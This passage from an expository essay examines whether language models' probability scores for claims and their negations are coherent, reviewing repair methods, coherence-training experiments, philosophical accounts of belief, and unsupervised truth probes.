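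Wang and Stengel-Eskin's results for stated probabilities on TriviaQA are more mixed. Asking separately and normalizing gave a much lower ECE than a joint prompt for Qwen3-8B (0.232 vs. 0.341) and Qwen3-1.7B (0.069 vs. 0.538). The joint prompt did slightly better for Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. With GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, separate prompts gave a better ECE but a worse AUC.

### Repairing a claim with its negation

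Wang and Stengel-Eskin describe two examples of researchers using logical relations to improve answers before DINCO. In *Maieutic Prompting* (2022), Jung and colleagues made answers more factual by selecting claims whose truth values stayed coherent when the claims were negated. Hou and colleagues (2025) detected hallucinations by combining a model's beliefs about a tree of logically related claims. Selecting claims is easier than normalizing, because a system can discard a claim that it judges inconsistently, whereas normalizing must still give that claim a score.

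Paleka and colleagues' ArbitrageForecaster does give every question a number. With GPT-4o mini, it made forecasts more consistent on the checks it used to adjust them, but it didn't reliably make them more accurate, even though more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate when the researchers compared different ones. Over all ten checks, the correlation between arbitrage profit and squared error was 0.62 on questions from prediction markets and 0.49 on questions from news articles. For one check on conditional probabilities, it was 0.92. But these correlations compare different models, so they don't show that making a given model more consistent will make it more accurate.

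The possible gain from a negation repair is also small. For a complement gap of 0.2, subtraction lowers the squared error by an average of 0.01 per claim. This is easy to miss because the errors that come from not knowing the future are much larger. The forecaster returns only the score for the original question, which can become less accurate even when the pair improves overall. Paleka and colleagues tested only a few versions because of the cost, so a repair that used more of the checks might do better.

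Repairing a negation pair helped more in a test of factual claims. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) took truth scores from a small model and moved each pair to the nearest coherent values. The share of correct verdicts rose from 52.7 to 61.2 per cent on negation pairs. It fell from 50.0 to 46.8 per cent on pairs that asked about the same claim in different ways, where the two scores should be equal. The test covered only 206 pairs in all, so the fall could easily be chance.

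A negation repair can improve verdicts when a model scores both a claim and its negation above 0.5 and so accepts both. Before the repair, the model gets exactly one of the two right. Afterward, it accepts only the one with the higher score, so it gets both right or both wrong. Accuracy on these pairs therefore rises if the true one usually has the higher score.

The guarantee about squared error doesn't apply to true-or-false verdicts. Suppose a model gives a true claim a score of 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in another. Averaging gives both wordings 0.45, which lowers the total squared error from 0.625 to 0.605. But if scores above 0.5 count as "true", averaging changes the verdict on the first wording from right to wrong, and the verdict on the second stays wrong.

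### Training for coherence

Repairing the scores doesn't change the model, and it takes extra prompts for every question. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes training the model to be coherent instead. The model would state probabilities for a set of related events, and training would penalize it for the largest profit an opponent could guarantee by betting against those probabilities. This requires no labelled answers. Andrews reports no experiments and recommends the penalty only as an addition to other training.

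Training for accuracy may improve coherence. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning to train a model on the outcomes of forecasts. The model's arbitrage violations fell, although the training didn't target consistency. This could help explain why accuracy and coherence are correlated across forecasters.

Dragonevskiy argues that training a model to predict text won't produce coherence by itself. Suppose half the texts about a claim come from a formal writer who accepts it and half from a chatty writer who denies it, and a prompt's style identifies the writer correctly 70 per cent of the time. A perfect predictor would then give the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal prompt and 0.3 in a chatty one. Both are good predictions of the next text, but they conflict as credences if the user's style is no evidence about the claim. More data or a larger model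 wouldn't remove the difference. The argument concerns changes of style and format, so it doesn't show that the scores for a claim and its negation must fail to add up within one format.

Dragonevskiy also tested a penalty like the one Andrews proposes. In the first experiment, a control group of copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to judge facts, and a second group also received a penalty for guaranteed profit. The penalty almost eliminated the complement gap on new claims, but the copies trained with it judged only 78.9 per cent of new facts correctly, compared with 86.2 per cent for the control group. Two of the four training runs did no better than chance on questions that required chaining several comparisons. In one kind of failure, the model gave every claim a score of about 0.5. In another, its scores were extreme and consistent but had little to do with the truth.

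The second experiment added a penalty for squared error on claims whose truth was known. The table averages each trained version's results over ten training runs. A model's gap is its median absolute gap across negation pairs.

| | Before training | Trained on facts only | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median complement gap | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.003 |
| New facts judged correctly | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
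| Chained comparisons answered correctly | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

Coherence no longer clearly reduced accuracy, but it didn't clearly improve it either. The differences of 1.6 and 2.6 points between the two trained versions are smaller than the variation between runs. Training on labelled facts produced almost all the improvement in judging facts but, if anything, widened the complement gap, so a model can become much more accurate without becoming more coherent.

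The squared-error penalty also improved coherence. On its own, it brought the gap down to about 0.24, because labelling a claim true and its negation false trains the model to score them in opposite ways. The profit penalty accounted for the rest of the improvement and was the only part that reduced conflicts between different formats of the same question.

A later experiment with Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, was more encouraging. After training with both penalties, it judged 82.2 per cent of new facts correctly, compared with 77.6 per cent for the control group, over six runs each. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, accuracy collapsed to 51.3 per cent in one of four runs. Four further runs with adjusted penalties avoided this, but four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved. No outside reviewers have checked the work. Its accuracy figures also count only right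 and wrong verdicts, so they don't show whether the trained models' scores were better calibrated.

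## What does passing or failing show about whether a model has credences?

A test can show that a model's scores for a claim and its negation sum to 1.3, but not whether those scores are degrees of belief. That depends on what belief is, and philosophers who write about language models disagree about whether belief requires coherence. If it requires some, a model that fails badly enough has no beliefs. But the same model may have irrational credences if coherence is only a standard that beliefs ought to meet.

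### Coherence as a mark of belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) looks for beliefs inside the model, in an internal representation of truth. This is a pattern in the activations that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to compute what to write. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts. That doesn't work on a model, but researchers can read and alter every number inside it, which they can't do with a person.

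In this account, a pattern is belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements. It should be accurate on questions we expect the model to get right. It should be coherent, which includes giving the same value to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should be uniform, so that one way of reading it works for statements about cities, numbers and everything else. Finally, the model should use it, so if researchers push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should stop recommending an umbrella for the rain.

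All of these requirements come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that people aren't perfectly coherent either, but are coherent enough for talk of their beliefs to be useful. So a complement gap weakens the case for attributing beliefs to a model but doesn't defeat it. Herrmann and Levinstein don't say how much incoherence is too much, so their account doesn't settle whether the mean gap of 0.29 in Qwen3.8-27B's truth scores rules out credences. Their requirements also apply to a pattern inside the model, whereas a truth score is an output, so a gap in the scores counts against belief only if the scores reflect that pattern.

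### Coherence as a standard for belief

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) separates the question of whether the norms of rationality apply to a model from the question of whether the model meets them. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster isn't, because the norms apply only to the person.

Hofweber and colleagues decide which models the norms of coherence apply to by starting from the idea that a false belief is defective. Imagining something false isn't defective, as when you imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant. A model trained only to predict text may represent the world, but its representations serve their purpose if they help to predict the text, even when they are false. So they aren't beliefs, and the norms don't apply. Training that rewards truthful answers can change this by giving the representations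 a new purpose. A camera that connects the model to its surroundings can do the same, as can training text that somebody selected for being true. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters can reward only what they think is true, and they leave open how much that matters.

For a model that does aim at truth, they use the accuracy argument to conclude that its credences ought to be coherent.

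They also have to say what a model's credence is. Their proposal rests on what they call the Minimal Assent Connection, which ties believing a claim to the probability of answering "yes" when asked about it. After the question "Is it the case that A?", we add up the probabilities of every way of assenting, such as "yes", "sure" or "I couldn't agree more". We do the same for every way of dissenting, and ignore evasive answers. Then

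credence in A = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent)).

Suppose a model gives 0.50 to "yes", 0.10 to other ways of assenting, 0.14 to "no", 0.01 to other ways of dissenting and 0.25 to evasions. Its credence is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. If we count only "yes" and "no", we get 0.50 / 0.64 = 0.78, which is the familiar truth score. Hofweber and colleagues treat this score as an approximation of the credence. They leave out answers such as "I am quite sure that A" so that they can ask whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credences.

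This definition doesn't require the credences in A and not-A to sum to one. Hofweber and colleagues leave that requirement out on purpose, because they regard it as a norm for credences rather than a condition for having them. Under their definition, a complement gap can at most count against the model's rationality, if the norms apply to that model. It can't show that the numbers aren't credences. Herrmann and Levinstein, by contrast, would treat a large enough gap as a reason to stop attributing beliefs to the model.

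The two papers also disagree about models that have only learned to predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein think it is a mistake to infer how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people still track the truth in some domains. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that a text predictor uses even an accurate model of the world only to predict text. But if the process that shaped a state determines what counts as a defect in it, then a false human belief that helps someone leave descendants isn't defective either. That conclusion seems wrong, so people must get the standard of truth from something other than evolution, and it isn't obvious why a text predictor couldn't get it from something other than its training.

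### Does conflicting text excuse a model?

Hofweber and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about failures. Models learn from text that contradicts itself, so a model's incoherent scores may result from learning that text faithfully. If the text conflicts enough, they say, a model could score both a claim and its negation above 50 per cent.

Disagreement between writers isn't enough to make a model's probabilities incoherent. Suppose 100 writers answer both questions, and 60 accept A while 40 accept not-A. A perfect predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for not-A, which sum to one. The same holds for any number of related claims if each writer is consistent, because an average of consistent opinions is always coherent. The probabilities can fail to sum to one if individual writers contradict themselves, or if different people answer the two questions. For example,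 "Is A true?" might appear mostly on websites whose readers accept A, and "Is A false?" on websites whose readers reject it. So a model's incoherent answers could reflect the text it learned from, but showing this requires evidence about who wrote what.

In a companion study, Hase and colleagues (2024) trained a model from scratch on partly synthetic text whose coherence they controlled. Hofweber and colleagues report that the model's probabilities appear to track how incoherent the text was, and they take this as largely favouring the view that rational norms affect models. The result seems to give that view little support, because a system that only predicts text could show the same pattern.

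### Training a model on its own conclusions

In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson tested whether a model could become more coherent without anyone correcting it. They trained 60 models from scratch on an artificial language that only ranks objects, where "a R b" puts a before b and "a S b" puts a after b. Each model's training texts came from 15 simulated authors, who each had a consistent ranking but disagreed with each other.

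To measure a model's credence in "a R b", the researchers hid the middle letter and recorded the probability the model gave to R. They then trained each model on its own output for 300 steps. At each step, the model continued texts that began with claims to which it already gave a high probability. The researchers kept sentences from the continuations it rated most probable, mixed in some of the original text, and trained the model on this mixture.

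This reduced several kinds of incoherence. For example, the order in which a prompt listed background sentences made less difference to the credences. The models also came closer to obeying a consequence of the multiplication rule:

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A).

The sums for negation pairs were already correct before the self-training, so they didn't improve. But we learn very little from this. In this language "a S b" is the negation of "a R b", and both probabilities come from one distribution over the same hidden letter in the same prompt, so they sum to one as long as the model expects an R or an S there. A real test would compare "a R b" with "b R a", which also contradicts it but needs a separate prompt. Betz and Richardson run nearly the same test when they check that "a R b" and "b S a" get equal credences, and they report progress on most of their consistency measures.

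Another of their improvements may not be an improvement in coherence. Betz and Richardson count a violation whenever the credence in "a R c" is lower than the product of the credences in "a R b" and "b R c". Suppose three authors rank the objects a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Two of the three put a before b, two put b before c, and only one puts a before c. Credences that match these shares are coherent, since they average three consistent rankings. But 1/3 is less than 2/3 × 2/3, so Betz and Richardson would count a violation. They acknowledge that this requirement isn't one of the laws of probability.

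They then gave the models a statement that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Through self-training, the models came to accept it with no significant loss of probabilistic coherence. When the models instead trained on the statement alongside a sample of their old beliefs, without generating new text, their scores on the ranking measure became more than four times worse.

Betz and Richardson conclude that suitably trained language models can be epistemic agents, with beliefs that they revise rationally. Their result shows that some coherence can arise from a model's own output, without a rule that imposes it. But the result comes from a language with two verbs, and the training rewarded agreement with what a model already held, true or not.

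### Is the fault in the beliefs or the measurement?

A model may fail because its scores misrepresent its beliefs. Matta and colleagues point out that incoherent scores show only that at least one of two assumptions is false, that the beliefs are coherent or that the scores represent them faithfully. Their set of tests, called C1, is meant to separate the two assumptions by rewording questions and answers. A faithful score shouldn't change if the meaning stays the same. If scores pass this check and are still incoherent, Matta and colleagues attribute the incoherence to the beliefs.

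None of the three measures in the researchers' main experiment passed every check. Truth scores and stated probabilities could jump from one end of the scale to the other when the model worded the same answer differently. The share of sampled responses that give an answer can't jump this way, because the researchers group equivalent answers before counting. But it changed by 0.163 on average when they reworded the question. Some of this change may be sampling noise. With 16 responses to each wording and a true share of 0.8 for both, the two measured shares would differ by about 0.11 on average.

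Matta and colleagues nevertheless attribute one failure to the model itself. They used questions that take two steps, like "In which country was the discoverer of penicillin born?" Supplying the answer to the first step, Alexander Fleming, leaves an easier question, so they expected confidence to rise or stay the same. When they measured confidence by the share of responses, it fell for 31 per cent of the questions. By their own rule, this drop can't be attributed to the model's beliefs, because that measure had failed a rewording check.

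In any case, the drop need not be incoherent. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that Louis Pasteur discovered penicillin and knows that Pasteur was born in France. They are then at least 90 per cent sure that the discoverer of penicillin was born in France. If they learn that the discoverer was Fleming, and they know nothing about him, they may be less than 30 per cent sure of any country. They have corrected a mistake, and their credences can be coherent throughout.

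Even a measure that passed the rewording checks might not be faithful. Suppose a model's credences in A and not-A are both 0.5, but a habit of answering "yes" raises both truth scores to 0.73. The scores stay at 0.73 however we word the claims, so the measure passes. But they sum to 1.46, so under C1 we would wrongly conclude that the model's coherent beliefs are incoherent. A faithful measure could also fail the checks, since a model's beliefs might themselves vary with the wording.

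Comparing the complement gap with the effect of a paraphrase is more informative than a pass or a fail. In Imel and Qi's miniature worlds, the gap was at least twice as large as the paraphrase effect, so general sensitivity to wording doesn't seem to explain all of it. But the gap also depended on how they described the second outcome. In a world with only red and blue tokens, "the token is blue" describes the same outcome as an explicit denial that the token is red. When they replaced descriptions like the first with explicit denials, the gap grew for two models and shrank for the third. Imel and Qi don't treat the numbers as internal beliefs, which they say would require further evidence.

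Accounts of belief differ on whether a model's habit of saying "yes" is part of its beliefs or an effect of how they are measured. Hofweber and colleagues define credence by the model's answers, so they count the habit as part of the credence. They call this revealed belief and accept that it would give wrong results for a model that lies. Herrmann and Levinstein can say that the model's internal pattern is coherent and its answers distort it. Laubrock's results for negated statements suggest that this is true of several base models.

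### Does every prompt have its own probabilities?

A more basic objection is that the two prompts are different contexts. A language model outputs probabilities of the next token given a particular text. No law of probability connects the chance of "yes" after one text with the chance of "yes" after another, so the model hasn't broken any law when the two sum to 1.3. Imel and Qi accept this, but reply that the numbers can be read as states that don't depend on wording only if they are consistent across the two prompts. A credence in a claim about a lake should be the same whether somebody asks about the claim or its negation.

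This reply seems right, but the objector could answer that the choice of question may itself be evidence, because people tend to ask about things that are true. Scores of 0.8 for A and 0.5 for not-A put the odds of A at 4 to 1 when the question is about A, and at 1 to 1 when it is about not-A. A coherent reasoner could give both scores if its credence in A was 2/3 before it saw the question, and if it thought that people ask about the true side two thirds of the time.

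The observed gaps don't fit this explanation. Qwen3.8-27B's truth scores for Li and colleagues' pairs summed to 0.74 on average, which would mean that people tend to ask about the false side. The same model's stated probabilities for the same pairs summed to 1.05, which would mean that people tend to ask about the true side. Imel and Qi also found gaps when the prompt included a record of what had happened, where the choice of question adds no information. In a smaller test, they reminded the models that the two outcomes were complementary. The reminder made Gemma more consistent, left Llama's consistency unchanged when the record was present, and increased Qwen's gap by about 0.1 when the record was absent.

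The objection does limit what a failure proves. A failure shows that the model isn't reporting a single number in both prompts, but the model may still have a credence within one or both of them.

### A probe trained to be coherent

If coherence were good evidence of belief, researchers could search a model's activations for something coherent and call it the model's beliefs. Burns and colleagues tried a version of this in 2022 with a method called contrast-consistent search. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, describe how it works. Researchers write two versions of each statement, such as one ending "is correct" and one ending "is incorrect", and record the model's activations for both. A probe turns the activations into two scores, p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average over all pairs of

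(1 - p⁺ - p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two scores sum to one. On its own it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 every time, so the second term penalizes a pair unless one of the scores is close to zero.

| p⁺, p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8, 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

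This method is appealing because the probe can be trained without labels showing which statements are true. Schouten and colleagues say that the resulting probes often identified true statements better than the model did when asked directly.

But the last two rows of the table have the same loss despite their opposite verdicts, because swapping the two scores never changes either term. We can therefore reverse a trained probe's verdicts on any statements we like without changing the loss. For 100 statements, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets of verdicts with the same loss, and only one is entirely right. Farquhar and colleagues proved essentially this in 2023. As Schouten and colleagues summarize it, for any probe the method finds, there is an arbitrary one with an identical loss.

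The proof is limited because it allows probes of any kind, whereas a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, can't produce every set of verdicts on new statements. A linear probe has to rely on some feature that the model represents in a simple way, and that feature might well be truth. However, Farquhar and colleagues found in experiments that probes trained without labels failed to reveal what the model knew when truth wasn't the most prominent feature of the text.

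A probe could find many other features. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest "believed by most Westerners" and "true and easy to verify", both of which would roughly satisfy the sums. A probe could also pick up the opinion of a person mentioned in the text. Schouten and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Zhu and colleagues on short stories in which a character may hold a false belief. Linear probes accurately detected both whether a statement was true in the story and whether the character believed it. The character's beliefs could be coherent without being the model's.

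The coherence may not even extend beyond the kind of pair the probe was trained on. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that the method's results didn't hold up when they reworded sentences with negations. Probes trained on labelled statements had the same weakness. Their accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once the data included negations.

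### What coherent truth scores would show

Coherent truth scores would be better evidence that a model has credences than a coherent probe would be. Researchers choose the probe because it makes the pairs sum to one, so its coherence is expected, but they don't choose truth scores that way. If a model's scores added up across many separate prompts, with varied wording and claims of varied difficulty, the best explanation would be that the scores all depended on some common estimate. Such a result would also rule out a strong habit of saying "yes" and most other faults that push the sums away from one.

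Passing wouldn't show what the model is estimating. A model that scored each claim by the share of people who would call it true, if they had to choose, would pass every test of this kind. So would a model that answered in the role of a character with consistent opinions. A model that replaced every credence p with 1 - p would misreport its credences but still pass the negation test, since (1 - p) + p is still one. A scorer that ignores the claims can pass particular tests by giving suitable constant scores. Checking accuracy can expose the constant and reversed scores. Distinguishing estimates of truth from estimates of common opinion requires claims on which the two differ, and it is hard to collect many on which experts are sure and the public is wrong.

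Evidence that the model uses the estimate would help more. Schouten and colleagues looked for this in Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They placed a premise before a hypothesis, moved the premise's activations along the direction a probe had identified with truth, and checked whether the hypothesis's activations shifted the right way along it. Their results suggest that these directions causally affect how the models draw conclusions from a text. But the probes' outputs also changed with things irrelevant to the truth, such as unrelated premises and strings of random characters. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the models would partly meet the requirement of use but fall short on coherence in some respects.

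### Sums that come out right by construction

Joint normalization makes the scores for any negation pair sum to one, even if the scores are random. For example, if they were 0.3 and 0.9, subtracting 0.1 from each would give 0.2 and 0.8. The normalized sum is therefore no evidence that the model is coherent. Normalization removes the relevant evidence, which is that the original scores summed to 1.2 instead of one.

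This is easy to overlook when the repair is part of the measurement. Schouten and colleagues compute a probe's final score as (1 - p⁻ + p⁺) / 2, the average of p⁺ and 1 - p⁻. If we swap the two statements, the final score p becomes 1 - p, whatever the probe has learned. Imel and Qi used the same average to repair their simulated agents, and they note that the perfect agreement between mirrored populations then holds by construction. Betz and Richardson similarly point out that when a language model is joined to a separate component that enforces consistency, the combined system's performance is no evidence either way about whether language skills alone can produce rational reasoning.

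A repaired score could still be a good estimate of a credence. If a model has coherent credences and a constant lean towards "yes", averaging the log-odds recovers the credences exactly. To test whether the repaired scores are good estimates, we need to check a sum that the repair doesn't guarantee. For example, we could repair each label's score using only its negation, then check whether the repaired scores for three exclusive labels sum to one.

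Li and colleagues' published averages allow a rough version of this check for Qwen3.8-27B. Before the repair, its truth scores for the three labels sum to about 0.72. Subtracting half of each complement gap raises the average score per label from 0.238 to 0.370, so the total becomes 1.11. A model that gave every statement the same score would have a repaired total of 1.5. Qwen's total is much closer to 1, which suggests that its scores for the positive and negated statements reflect some of the same information. But this is an average over 160 items, so totals that are too high on some items could be cancelling totals that are too low on others.
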